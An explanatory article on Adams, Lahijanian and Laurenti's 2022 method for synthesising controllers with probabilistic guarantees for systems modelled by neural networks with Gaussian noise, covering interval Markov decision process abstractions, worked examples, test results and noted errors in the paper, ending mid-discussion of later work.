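# Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti on controllers with formal guarantees for neural network models of dynamics

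## The problem: controlling a system known only through a neural network

A controller is a rule that picks what a machine does next, such as which way a car steers. Control synthesis means computing such a rule from descriptions of the machine and its job. Formal synthesis also produces a proof, for example that the controller finishes the job with probability at least 0.95. Such proofs have generally relied on fairly simple equations for the machine's motion. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) extends them to machines whose motion is described only by a trained neural network plus random noise.

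The six-page letter appeared in IEEE Control Systems Letters in May 2022. Steven Adams and Luca Laurenti worked at the Delft Center for Systems and Control at TU Delft in the Netherlands, and Morteza Lahijanian at the University of Colorado Boulder. Laurenti's TU Delft staff page, *Dr. L. (Luca) Laurenti*, gives the aim of his research as data-driven systems "provably robust to interactions with a dynamic and uncertain world". In 2023, a workshop on formal verification at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) named the work of Adams and colleagues an outstanding paper.

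### Why learn the dynamics, and why good predictions are not enough

A system's dynamics are the rule by which its state changes from one moment to the next. Textbook mechanics gives this rule for a pendulum, but there may be no usable equation for a machine with complicated physics or with a component whose inner workings the engineer cannot inspect. It is often easier to record the system's state, the action taken, and the state that followed. A neural network can learn from these data to predict the next state from the current state and action. Adams and colleagues note that such networks are data-efficient, can represent complicated behaviour, and are used in reinforcement learning, where a learned model helps to train the controller.

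Recent papers use learned models of dynamics to control robots. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) uses a network that maps a robot's state and control input to its next state, and updates the network while the robot runs. *SkyJEPA* (2026) describes a model trained entirely on simulated data and used to control quadrotors in outdoor flight.

A network with small prediction errors can still be a poor basis for a controller. Planning looks many steps ahead, and each prediction becomes the input to the next, so after the first step the network works from a state that is already slightly wrong. *SkyJEPA* describes how small one-step errors can grow into large ones over a long run. The search for a good controller adds to the problem because it favours actions that look good in the model, including those that look good only because the model is wrong. In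 the words of *Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026), an optimizer "begins to exploit the model rather than the system it stands for". *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) adds that training minimises prediction error while the agent maximises reward, so the two aims can diverge, and lists catastrophic failure among the possible results.

Even if the network were perfect, noise would pose another difficulty. The same controller, started twice from the same place, may succeed once and fail once, and a low prediction error doesn't measure how often it fails. Simulation can estimate this for the starting points tested, but a proof has to cover every starting point in a region. To address this, Adams and colleagues treat the network plus noise as the system and bound its probability of success. How well the network matches the machine is a separate question, which Lahijanian and Laurenti had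 already raised. In *Strategy Synthesis for Partially-known Switched Stochastic Systems* (Jackson, Frew, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021), which used Gaussian processes instead of neural networks, they and two co-authors observed that the guarantees of model-based methods "apply only to the model of the system".

### The neural network dynamic model

The model in the letter is

x(k+1) = f_a(x(k)) + v(k), with v(k) drawn from N(0, Cov).

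Here x(k) is the state at step k, a list of n numbers. The action a comes from a finite set, and f_a is a feed-forward neural network trained for that action, so a system with seven actions has seven networks. The term v(k) is Gaussian noise, drawn independently at each step, with mean zero and a fixed covariance. The noise must be non-degenerate, which means that it pushes the state in every direction.

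Each network has maximum-likelihood weights, the single setting under which the training data are most probable. The weights are constant after training, and all the randomness comes from v(k). A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over its weights, and Laurenti and others study such networks in related work.

Given a state x and an action a, the next state follows a bell curve whose centre is the network's prediction f_a(x). The probability of landing in a region X is the share of that curve lying over X:

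T_a(X | x) = ∫_X N(x′ | f_a(x), Cov) dx′.

An action can select a feedback controller instead of commanding a motor directly. Adams and colleagues give the example of a network in closed loop with several feedback controllers, which are existing rules that use the current state to steer the system towards a target. In their car example, the state consists of the car's position and orientation, and seven actions switch among feedback controllers that steer the car to a given orientation. The new controller decides when to switch between them. The method requires a finite set of actions, and Adams and colleagues leave continuous actions to future work.

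### Writing the task down

A proof needs an exact statement of the job. The user marks regions of the state space, for instance an obstacle O and a destination D. As the system moves, it leaves a trace: a list recording, for each step, which marked regions contain the state. A formula of linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) is either true or false of such a trace. Its parts are:

- a region's name, true when the state is in that region;
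- ¬φ ("not") and φ1 ∧ φ2 ("and");
- φ1 U φ2 ("until"): φ2 holds at some step of the trace, and φ1 holds at every step before it;
- F φ ("eventually"), short for "true U φ": φ holds at some step;
- G φ ("globally"), short for ¬F¬φ: φ holds at every step of the trace.

Wells, Kavraki and colleagues (2020), in *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems*, also include an operator "next". The letter's definition leaves it out, and neither of the letter's two tasks needs it. The tasks are

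φ1 = G(¬O) ∧ F(D), avoid O and eventually reach D;

φ2 = G(¬O) ∧ F(D1) ∧ F(D2), avoid O and eventually reach both D1 and D2.

φ1 is a reach-avoid task. In φ2 the car can make the two visits in either order, so a controller needs some memory, because the right move from a given position depends on whether the car has already been to D1. A strategy in the letter is therefore a function of the whole path so far, not only the present state.

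A path satisfies the formula if some initial stretch of it does. Wells and colleagues compare this to a system that can declare its execution complete once it has met its goals. In φ1, G(¬O) therefore requires a path to avoid O only up to the step at which it first reaches D. A path that reaches D at step 5 and enters O at step 9 satisfies φ1 because its first five steps do. A path that enters O at step 3 and reaches D at step 5 fails, because every initial stretch that includes D also includes O.

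### Why the run has to end

Ordinary linear temporal logic is defined over infinite runs, which makes it a poor fit for systems with Gaussian noise. The noise is unbounded, so under any controller there is always some probability of a push large enough to force the state out of a given bounded region. Let p be the largest share of the noise distribution that the region can contain, wherever the distribution is centred. This share is less than one, and the probability of staying inside for k steps is at most p^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows. The state therefore eventually leaves the region with probability one.

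Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) give a simple example in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*. The state is a single number, the next state equals the command plus standard Gaussian noise, and the safe region runs from −1 to 1. Even with the best command, which is always zero, the state has at least a 30% chance of escaping at each step. After ten steps, only about 2% of runs are still inside. Because escape becomes more likely the longer the system runs, *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) works with the probability of leaving within a set number of steps.

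The car in the letter has a milder version of the problem. In the preprint's appendix, Adams and colleagues list a road 10 units long and 2 wide, with a noise variance of 0.1 in each position coordinate, a standard deviation of about 0.32. Even if a controller could aim the car at the exact middle of the road at every step, the noise would push it off the road about once in 630 steps. The chance of leaving the road within 1,000 steps would then be about 79%, and real controllers can only do worse. Over the few dozen steps of an overtaking manoeuvre, though, the same noise still allows a high probability of success.

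If the task were to stay on the road for ever, every controller would score zero, so the scores could not be used to choose between them. In *Synergistic Offline-Online Control Synthesis via Local Gaussian Process Regression*, Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) gave a similar reason for using LTLf in a related setting, where infinite behaviours have "trivial probabilities". For disturbances confined to a known bounded set, by contrast, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) proved in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* that some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe for ever exactly when the safe region contains a robust invariant set, one that the state cannot leave whatever disturbance occurs. Under non-degenerate Gaussian noise, no bounded set has that property.

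### Interval Markov decision processes

A continuous state space has infinitely many points, so the letter's method divides it into a finite grid of cells and analyses moves between cells. Two points in one cell generally have different chances of moving to a neighbouring cell, so the method describes the probability of each move with an interval rather than a single number.

An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. For every state q, action a and possible next state q′, it also has a lower and an upper bound on the probability of moving from q to q′ under a. The states are labeled with the region names that the task refers to. For each state and action, the lower bounds must add up to at most one and the upper bounds to at least one, since otherwise no probability distribution would fit between them.

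Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024), in *IntervalMDP.jl*, a paper on a software package for such models, include an example with three states. The third, q3, is a sink: once there, the system stays. The intervals for the other two are:

| Current state | Action | to q1 | to q2 | to q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | a1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| q1 | a2 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
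| q2 | a1 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| q2 | a2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.5 | exactly 0.4 |

Suppose the goal is to reach q3. The controller chooses an action, and an imagined adversary then picks any probabilities that fall within that row's ranges and add up to one. With one step left, the adversary gives q3 the lowest probability it can. From q1, that is 0.2 under a1 and 0.1 under a2, so the controller chooses a1. From q2, it is 0.3 under a1 and 0.4 under a2, so the controller chooses a2.

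With two steps left, landing in q1 has value 0.2, landing in q2 has value 0.4 and landing in q3 has value 1. Mathiesen and colleagues describe how to find the adversary's best reply. Each state first gets its lower bound, then the remaining probability goes to the least valuable state until it reaches its upper bound, then to the next least valuable. From q1 under a1, the lower bounds use up 0.3. Of the remaining 0.7, q1 takes 0.5 and q2 takes 0.2. The final probabilities are 0.5 for q1, 0.3 for q2 and 0.2 for q3, which give a value of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.42. The same procedure under a2 gives 0.34, so the controller again chooses a1, which guarantees 0.42.

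If the strategy stays the same but a helper who wants the controller to succeed replaces the adversary, the figure rises to 0.88. The strategy therefore reaches q3 within two steps with a probability between 0.42 and 0.88, its satisfaction bounds, for any true probabilities within the intervals. The gap between the bounds comes from the width of the intervals and would disappear if every interval shrank to a point.

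The toy system eventually reaches q3 with probability one, because every row gives q3 a probability of at least 0.1. The IMDPs in the letter have no such guarantee, because they contain an extra state for everything outside the safe region, and a run that enters that state never leaves it.

### The synthesis problem, and what came before

Adams and colleagues start with a neural network dynamic model, a closed and bounded region X_safe and an LTLf formula φ about marked regions inside it. They seek the strategy that maximises the probability that a path satisfies φ while remaining in X_safe. This must mean remaining there until the task is done, since the state is bound to leave eventually. Jackson and colleagues had stated the condition explicitly for their Gaussian process version, requiring that some initial stretch of the path satisfy the formula and lie entirely in the region.

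Much of the method existed by 2019. In *Efficiency through Uncertainty* (2019), an Oxford team including Cauchi, Laurenti and Lahijanian solved a problem of this kind for systems with known linear equations. In these systems, the next state is a matrix times the current state, plus Gaussian noise, and the action selects the matrix. The team turned the system into an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), treated synthesis as a game between a player who picks actions and a player who picks probabilities, and proved that the resulting bounds hold for the original system. The method could verify models with more than ten continuous variables.

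Methods for neural network models lagged behind. Adams and colleagues describe the existing ones as "limited to simple safety properties" and say they often ignore noise. Control barrier functions, which certify that a system stays inside a set, do not require a grid but typically cannot express a task like φ2. Grid methods can, but they generally relied on simple analytical equations. In the 2019 work, a matrix maps each straight-sided cell to another straight-sided shape, so mapping the cell's corners is enough to find every state the system could reach before noise is added. A neural network bends the cell into a shape that is intractable to compute exactly, so the interval for each move has to be found another way.

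## The proof: from network to finite model to controller

Adams and colleagues follow the plan of the 2019 method for linear systems. Most of the new mathematics is in how they bound the probability of each move between cells, where a neural network replaces the matrix.

### Rescaling the noise and laying the grid

The noise in different coordinates can be correlated, which makes the probability of landing in a cell hard to compute. The method therefore changes coordinates first. The covariance matrix factors as Cov = VΛVᵀ. The columns of V are directions along which the noise is uncorrelated, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance in each of those directions. Multiplying the state by

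M = Λ^(−1/2) Vᵀ

turns the axes onto those directions and stretches or shrinks each one. In the new coordinates the noise is independent across axes and has variance one along each.

The car's noise is uncorrelated, with a variance of 0.1 in each position coordinate and 0.01 in the orientation, so M multiplies the positions by about 3.16 and the orientation by 10. The road becomes 31.6 units by 6.3, and one unit of length equals one standard deviation of noise.

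Adams and colleagues lay the grid in these coordinates, so every cell is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Each region named in the task must be a union of whole cells, so that all points in a cell have the same label. When a grid doesn't meet this condition, Cauchi and colleagues give a cell a region's label only if the cell lies entirely inside the region. The lower bound on success still holds, but the upper bound needs a correction. A grid can match any rectangular region when the covariance is diagonal, as in all three of the letter's tests. If the noise is correlated, a rectangular obstacle can become a slanted shape in these coordinates, and boxes cannot tile it exactly.

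Since the noise is independent across axes, the probability of landing in a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. Let m = M f_a(x) be the network's prediction in the new coordinates, and let the target cell q′ run from s_l to t_l along axis l. Then

T_a(q′ | x) = g(m) = ∏_l ½ [ erf((m_l − s_l)/√2) − erf((m_l − t_l)/√2) ],

where erf is the error function, a standard function for areas under the bell curve. The current state x enters this formula only through m. To bound the probability of moving from a cell q to q′, it is enough to know where m can lie as x ranges over q.

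### Enclosing the network's predictions

The exact set of predictions from a cell is intractable to compute, so Adams and colleagues enclose it in a larger, simpler set. They do this with linear relaxation, a technique from neural network verification, in the form given in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020).

A feed-forward network alternates between linear matrix multiplications and nonlinear activation functions. Linear relaxation places one straight line below each activation function and another above it. These lines need to bound the function only over the inputs that the unit can receive when x is in the cell. The ReLU, a common activation function, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. *Fast and Complete* (2020) points out that a ReLU whose input keeps the same sign over the whole region needs no relaxation, because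 it is linear there.

A ReLU whose input can change sign needs a linear relaxation. If the input ranges from −1 to 1, the upper line rises from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right end. At an input of zero, the line is 0.5 above the true output of 0. If a smaller cell narrows the range to between −0.5 and 0.5, this error falls to 0.25. Smaller cells therefore tighten the bounds, because fewer units can change sign and those that still can have tighter lines.

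The next task is to combine the lines for single units into bounds on the whole network. As *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes, the calculation first finds the range of inputs to each unit. It then works backward from the output layer, multiplying the slopes of the lines by the weight matrices along the way. Where a unit enters with a negative coefficient, its upper line contributes to the lower bound and its lower line to the upper bound. The result is a pair of linear functions (which may include a constant term) such that

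f_low(z) ≤ M f_a(M⁻¹z) ≤ f_up(z)

for every point z in the rescaled cell, coordinate by coordinate.

At a single point z, the two functions confine the prediction to a box with opposite corners f_low(z) and f_up(z). Proposition 1 of the letter shows that every prediction from a cell lies in the convex hull of the boxes at the cell's corners, the smallest convex shape that contains all these boxes. The method therefore computes boxes only at the corners and takes their hull. An n-dimensional cell has 2ⁿ corners, which means 8 for the car and 32 for a five-dimensional system.

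Any point z in the cell is a weighted average of the corners. Because f_low and f_up are linear, their values at z are averages of their corner values, with the same weights. Each point in the box at z is therefore the same weighted average of the points at the same relative position in the corner boxes, so it lies in the hull.

### From an enclosure to an interval

The probability of moving from q to q′ lies between the smallest and largest values of g over the hull. Cauchi and colleagues had shown that g is log-concave, meaning that the graph of its logarithm never falls below a line segment joining two of its points. Any local maximum of such a function is also a global maximum, so a standard hill-climbing algorithm will find the largest value.

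Minimizing a log-concave function is harder in general, but Lemma 1 of the letter shows that the minimum over the hull always occurs at a vertex, so it is enough to evaluate g at each vertex. Any point in the hull is a weighted average of vertices, and by log-concavity, log g at that point is at least the average of log g at the vertices with the same weights. That average is at least the smallest of the vertex values, so g at the point is at least as large as g at some vertex.

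A grid of 10,000 cells has 100 million ordered pairs of cells for each action, and solving an optimisation problem for every pair would take a long time. Theorem 1 replaces the optimisation with function evaluations. It first enlarges the hull to the smallest box around it with sides parallel to the axes. Within a box, each coordinate of m can vary independently of the others, so the problem splits into one small problem per axis. Along each axis, the probability depends only on the distance from m_l to the centre of the target cell, and it falls as the distance grows. This gives two rules:

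- For the upper bound, evaluate g at the point of the box nearest to the target cell's centre, which is the centre itself if the box contains it.
- For the lower bound, evaluate g at the point of the box farthest from the centre along every axis.

A one-dimensional example in rescaled units illustrates the rules. The network's prediction rises linearly from 0.2 at one end of the source cell to 1.2 at the other, and the target cell is [0, 1], with its centre at 0.5. The table gives the resulting interval for the whole source cell and for each of its halves.

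| Source cell | Range of predictions | Farthest point | Lower bound | Nearest point | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.2 to 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.306 | 0.5 | 0.383 |
| Left half | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.367 | 0.5 | 0.383 |
| Right half | 0.7 to 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.306 | 0.7 | 0.376 |

Splitting the cell cuts the interval's width from 0.077 to 0.016 for the left half, but only to 0.070 for the right half. Because the benefit is uneven, the letter has a rule for choosing which cells to split.

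In one dimension the hull is already a box, so Theorem 1 gives the same bounds as the hull would. In two dimensions its bounds can be much looser. Suppose the predictions lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (2, 2) and the target is the unit square centred at (2, 0). Along the diagonal, the probability of landing in the target ranges from 0.023 to 0.058. The smallest box around the diagonal also includes the points (2, 0) and (0, 2), which the network never predicts from this cell. Theorem 1 evaluates g at those two points and gives an interval from 0.004 to 0.147.

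In exchange, the bounds take much less computation. Target cells that lie in the same direction from the box share the same nearest and farthest points, so Adams and colleagues group the cells by direction and find the points once per group. In their tests they used Theorem 1 for nearly all the bounds, but checked the vertices of the hull for the lower bounds on target cells that overlap the enclosure of the predictions. They report that this mixture gave a good balance between precision and speed.

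### Leaving the safe region

Let q_u be the IMDP's extra state for everything outside X_safe. The probability of leaving is one minus the probability of landing in X_safe, so the bounds for a move from q to q_u satisfy

lower bound ≤ 1 − max over x in q of T_a(X_safe | x),

upper bound ≥ 1 − min over x in q of T_a(X_safe | x).

These formulas are from the published letter. The preprint has q_u where X_safe should be. If the safe region in the one-dimensional example is [−3, 3], the chance of leaving it is between 0.003 and 0.036 across the whole source cell.

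The state q_u is absorbing, meaning that no run leaves it, because in the synthesis problem a car that drives off the road before finishing its task has failed, even if it later returns.

### Computing the strategy

The cells, the extra state and the intervals form an IMDP. Its states record where the system is, but the task may also depend on where it has been. Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti therefore translate the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and rules for moving between them as it reads the trace one step at a time. A trace satisfies the formula exactly when it takes the automaton to an accepting state.

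For φ2, which requires the car to visit D1 and D2 while avoiding O, five automaton states are enough: no visit yet, D1 only, D2 only, both, and failure. The number of states grows quickly as destinations are added. For tasks of this kind, Wells and colleagues obtained automata with 10 states for three destinations and 1,026 for ten, and their translation tool ran out of memory at eighteen.

The method then combines the automaton with the IMDP. Each state of the combined model is a pair (q, s), where q is a cell and s is an automaton state, so a grid of 1,000 cells gives about 5,000 pairs for φ2. The probability interval for moving from (q, s) to (q′, s′) is the same as for moving from q to q′ if the automaton goes from s to s′ when it reads the label of q′. Any other move has probability zero. Whatever the original task, the goal is now to reach a pair whose automaton state is accepting.

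The strategy sought is the one that does best against the worst adversary:

π* = arg max_π min_ξ P(the path satisfies φ | π, ξ, start in q),

where π ranges over strategies and ξ over adversaries. Robust dynamic programming solves this problem by repeating the step-by-step calculation from the three-state example. Let V_k(q, s) be the probability of finishing within k steps that the controller can guarantee from (q, s). It is one whenever s is accepting. For every other pair, V_0 is zero and

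V_{k+1}(q, s) = max_a min_γ Σ_{q′} γ(q′) V_k(q′, s′),

where γ ranges over the probability distributions that fit the intervals for q and a. The calculation continues until the values settle, and the best action at each pair then gives the strategy. The running time is polynomial in the number of states.

The strategy chooses each action based only on the current pair. Wells and colleagues note that such a strategy still depends on history in the original model, because the automaton state stores the relevant part of the past.

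The adversary and its helpful counterpart then give this strategy's satisfaction bounds, p_low(q) and p_up(q). The upper bound applies to this strategy only, as Jackson and colleagues observed in their 2021 paper on synthesis with Gaussian processes. Suppose one action succeeds with probability between 0.6 and 0.7, and another with probability between 0.5 and 0.9. The method picks the first action because 0.6 is the better guarantee, and it reports an upper bound of 0.7, even though the second action might succeed 90% of the time. To find an upper bound for all strategies, Jackson and colleagues solve a second problem, in which the controller and the adversary both maximise the probability of success.

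### Why the bounds hold for the continuous system

Using the strategy on the continuous system is straightforward. At each step, the controller finds the cell that contains the current state, updates the automaton state, and looks up the action for that pair. In symbols, if cell(x) is the cell containing x, the strategy for the continuous system is

π*_x(x₀, x₁, …, x_N) = π*(cell(x₀), cell(x₁), …, cell(x_N)),

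where both sides also take the actions chosen so far.

Theorem 2 of the letter concerns a neural network dynamic model, a closed and bounded region X_safe and an LTLf formula φ over regions inside it. Let the IMDP be the abstraction described above, let π* be the max-min strategy with satisfaction bounds p_low and p_up, and let π*_x be its translation to the continuous system. Then, for every initial state x₀ in X_safe,

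P(the path satisfies φ | π*_x, start at x₀) ∈ [ p_low(cell(x₀)), p_up(cell(x₀)) ].

The theorem holds because the adversary can always choose the true transition probabilities. At any point x in a cell q, the system has a definite probability of moving to each cell, and the intervals contain all of these probabilities by construction. If the adversary chooses a different distribution, that distribution is at least as bad for the controller. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) uses the inclusion of the true probabilities, together with the absorbing failure state, as its definition of a sound abstraction.

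For the full proof, Adams and colleagues refer to an argument that Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022) gave in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*. It is an induction on the number of steps. Leaving the automaton state out of the notation, let P_k(x) be the true probability that the strategy finishes within k steps from x, and let p_k(q) be the lowest value to which the adversary can hold it from cell q. With no steps left, the two are equal: both are one if the task is complete and zero otherwise. Now suppose that P_{k−1} is at least p_{k−1} everywhere, and let a be the action that the strategy picks in q. Then, for any x in q,

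P_k(x) ≥ Σ_{q′} T_a(q′ | x) p_{k−1}(q′) ≥ min_γ Σ_{q′} γ(q′) p_{k−1}(q′) = p_k(q).

The first inequality replaces the true chance of success after landing in q′ with the guaranteed chance for that cell. The second holds because the true distribution T_a(· | x) is one of the distributions γ that the adversary minimises over. As k grows, p_k approaches p_low, which proves the lower bound. Replacing the adversary with a helper and reversing the inequalities proves the upper bound. The version by Jackson and colleagues also minimises over actions, because it covers every strategy.

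A system may visit the same cell several times, at a different point each time. The proof covers this case because the adversary can choose a new distribution at every step.

The adversary can also choose distributions that no point in the cell produces. In the one-dimensional example, the probability of landing in [0, 1] is lowest, at 0.306, when the prediction is 1.2, and the probability of landing in the neighbouring cell [1, 2] is lowest, at 0.176, when the prediction is 0.2. The prediction cannot be both at once, and the true probability of landing in one cell or the other is never below 0.543. But the intervals bound each probability separately, so the adversary can set both to their minimum, for a total of 0.482. The theorem still holds with these extra distributions, but they widen the bounds on any given strategy.

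## The computational tests, and whether a finer grid helps

Theorem 2 holds on any grid, but on a coarse grid the satisfaction bounds may be as wide as 0 to 1. Adams and colleagues therefore begin with a few large cells, compute a strategy and its bounds, split some of the cells, and compute again.

### Which cells to split

Every round splits a fixed number of cells, the ones with the highest score. With a sign error corrected, the score of a cell q is

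θ(q) = [p_up(q) − p_low(q)] × Σ_a Σ_{q′} [P_up(q′, a, q) − P_low(q′, a, q)],

where P_low and P_up are the ends of the interval for moving from q′ to q under action a. The first factor is the gap between the satisfaction bounds for a run that starts in q. The second adds up the widths of the intervals for all moves into q, so it measures how freely the adversary can steer runs towards q or away from it. A cell scores high when the outcome from it is unclear and the adversary also has a lot of control over how often runs land there.

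The preprint and the published letter both give the first factor as p_low − p_up, which makes every score zero or negative. Adams and colleagues define the score as a function that is never negative, so the reversed sign is almost certainly a misprint. Suppose cell A has bounds of 0.2 and 0.9 and a total incoming width of 3, while cell B has bounds of 0.90 and 0.95 and a total incoming width of 10. With the corrected factor, p_up − p_low, A scores 2.1 and B scores 0.5, so the method splits A. With the printed sign, the scores are −2.1 and −0.5, so the method would split B, even though its bounds are already close together and splitting it can improve them little.

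Each split halves a cell into two boxes along one axis of the rescaled coordinates, to shrink the hull that encloses the network's predictions. The rule in the preprint measures how much the linear functions f_low and f_up stretch each edge of the cell, and splits the cell along the axis with the largest stretch under any action. Parallel edges stretch equally because the functions are linear. If a function multiplies its input by a matrix A, an edge along axis l stretches by a factor equal to the length of A's l-th column. For a matrix with columns (0.5, 0) and (2, 1), the factors are 0.5 and 2.24, so the method splits the cell along the second axis.

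This factor doesn't depend on the edge's length. Where the network is nearly linear, the matrix hardly changes from one split to the next, so the rule as written can cut the same axis repeatedly. If the cell in the example starts as a square with sides of length one, three cuts shorten its second side to an eighth. That side then stretches to a length of only 0.28, compared with 0.5 for the first side, but the rule would still cut the second side again.

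### Three tests on a laptop

Adams and colleagues ran three tests on a laptop with an Intel Core i7 processor and 16 GB of memory. The preprint's table of noise levels and network sizes lists the tests in a different order from the text and swaps the formulas φ1 and φ2. In the table here, the tasks come from the text and the other settings come from the preprint's table.

| System | Task | Actions | Hidden layers × neurons | Listed noise variance | Final states | Time |
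|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 3-D | φ1 | 7 | 4 × 50 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 | about 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| Nonlinear system, 2-D | φ2 | 4 | 3 × 20 | 0.2 in each coordinate | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| Larger system, 5-D | φ1 | 3 | 5 × 100 | 0.05 in each coordinate | about 15,000 | 2 hours |

The car has to overtake a stationary obstacle. Adams and colleagues colour a starting cell green if its lower bound is at least 0.95, red if its upper bound is below 0.95, and orange otherwise. A red cell can still have a good chance of success, since a cell with an upper bound of 0.94 is red. The upper bound also applies only to the current strategy. On the first grid, some lower bounds were uninformative, so the method had little basis for choosing between actions. Later rounds found better strategies, and some red cells turned green.

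Refinement left large cells where the outcome was clear and put small ones in critical places such as the corners of the obstacle. According to the preprint, the final grid had about 10,000 cells, about a fifth as many as a uniform grid with the same smallest cell, which would need about 50,000. The number of intervals grows with the square of the number of cells, so refinement reduces it about 25-fold. The published letter omits both the 10,000 count and the one-fifth comparison.

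The 2-D test uses the dynamics, map and task from the 2021 paper by Jackson and colleagues on synthesis with Gaussian processes. Adams and colleagues report bounds similar to those in the 2021 paper, even though their own test assumed noisier data. The 5-D test took 2 hours, including 1.5 hours to build the abstractions. Adams and colleagues report that for a large part of the domain, the strategy either almost always or almost never completes the task.

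The settings listed for the 5-D test cannot produce that result. Three of the five coordinates must stay between −0.4 and 0.4, and a variance of 0.05 means a standard deviation of 0.22. Even if the network's prediction is at the exact centre, all three coordinates stay inside with a probability of only 0.93³, or about 0.80. The probability of success from any start outside D is therefore at most 0.80, and no valid lower bound can be close to one. The conflict would disappear if 0.05 were the standard deviation, but then the other rows might also list standard deviations. Otherwise the listed noise or region must be wrong.

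The tests also show how quickly a grid becomes coarse as the number of dimensions grows. A uniform two-dimensional grid of 1,500 cells has about 39 divisions per axis. The same calculation gives 22 for the car and 7 for the 5-D system. Keeping 39 divisions per axis in five dimensions would take about 90 million cells. Network size was less of an obstacle, although the largest networks in the preprint's table have 100 neurons per layer, not the "hundreds of neurons per layer" stated in the abstract.

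Adams and colleagues neither ran another synthesis method on these problems nor timed their own method on a uniform grid, so the running times have no baseline. They give no measured success rates for the original systems that produced the training data. Their figures show individual simulated paths, and readers cannot tell from these how far the true probability of success lies above the lower bound.

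### A pendulum on a cart

A later master's thesis at TU Delft, ten Voorde's *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions* (2024), supervised by Adams and Laurenti, did measure success rates. It applied the method to a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright while moving along a short rail. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Each of the three actions selects a controller that balances the pole while pushing the cart one way, the other way, or not at all. For each action, ten Voorde trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons.

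The first experiment tested only the controller without a push. The task was to reach a target region within 20 steps, or two seconds, without leaving the allowed range. Ten Voorde examined a slice of the state space in which the cart and pole start at low speeds. In simulation, the controller succeeded in nearly every run from many of the cells in this slice, but the method could not certify any of them at 0.95.

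The second experiment used all three controllers and a uniform grid of 25,600 cells. Computing the abstraction took 76.7 minutes, and computing the strategy took another 748 seconds. Again, no cell in the slice reached 0.95. This time the strategy also performed poorly. Its highest success rate in the slice was about 0.38, it switched rapidly between controllers, and none of the plotted runs completed the task. The success rates were nearly the same for the networks and the simulated cart, so errors in the networks do not explain the failure.

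Ten Voorde attributes the poor strategy to the choice of controllers, the size of the cells and the looseness of the linear bounds. The cells were very large relative to the noise. For the cart's position, the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.0014 metres, while each cell was 0.125 metres wide. Across the four coordinates of the cart and pole, the cells were between 36 and 107 standard deviations wide. Cells one standard deviation wide would have required a grid of about 600 billion cells. In the letter's car test, an average cell was about 0.6 standard deviations wide, going by the listed variances.

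### A finer grid can loosen the bounds

Adams and colleagues state that the gap between the satisfaction bounds "monotonically decreases" as the cells shrink, and that the strategy is therefore optimal on an infinitely fine grid. They prove neither statement, and the first is false in general, as the earlier one-dimensional example shows.

In that example the network's predictions from the source cell range from 0.2 to 1.2, and the probability of landing in the target cell [0, 1] lies between 0.306 and 0.383. Now split the target in half and leave the source cell alone:

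| Target | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.306 | 0.383 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.127 | 0.197 |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.170 | 0.197 |
| Sum of the halves | 0.297 | 0.395 |

The lower bound for the left half of [0, 1] comes from a prediction of 1.2, and the one for the right half from a prediction of 0.2. No single prediction gives both bounds, but the adversary may combine them. If [0, 1] is the goal and unit cells cover the rest of a safe region from −3 to 3, the other intervals are wide enough to allow this. Splitting the goal in half then lowers the guaranteed chance of reaching it in one step from 0.306 to 0.297. Better bounds on the network would not help, because the intervals in this example are already exact.

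The letter's refinement makes partial splits of this kind, since each round changes only some of the cells. A split can still help overall, because the two halves have tighter intervals for moves out of them. Gracia and Lahijanian also note that a finer grid can make bounds worse. One safeguard is to keep the strategies from earlier rounds and use the one with the best lower bound for the starting point. Theorem 2 applies to each strategy, so the guarantee then never gets worse from one round to the next.

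### The limit of an infinitely fine grid

Even if the gap sometimes widens along the way, it could still shrink to zero in the end. In April 2026, Gracia and Lahijanian studied this question for a broad class of finite models in which an adversary picks the distribution for each transition from an allowed set. They call a method asymptotically optimal if, as the largest cell shrinks, both bounds and the controller's true performance converge to the best achievable probability. They proved that this happens for every LTLf task with a fixed time limit if each set of allowed distributions shrinks to a single point, a condition they call vanishing ambiguity.

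They also proved that one common way of building an IMDP can fail. This method divides the possible disturbances into pieces of known probability. For each piece, it computes the reachable set, which is the set of all states the system could reach from the source cell under those disturbances. The lower bound for a target cell is the total probability of the pieces whose reachable sets lie entirely inside the target, and the upper bound is the total for all pieces whose reachable sets touch it.

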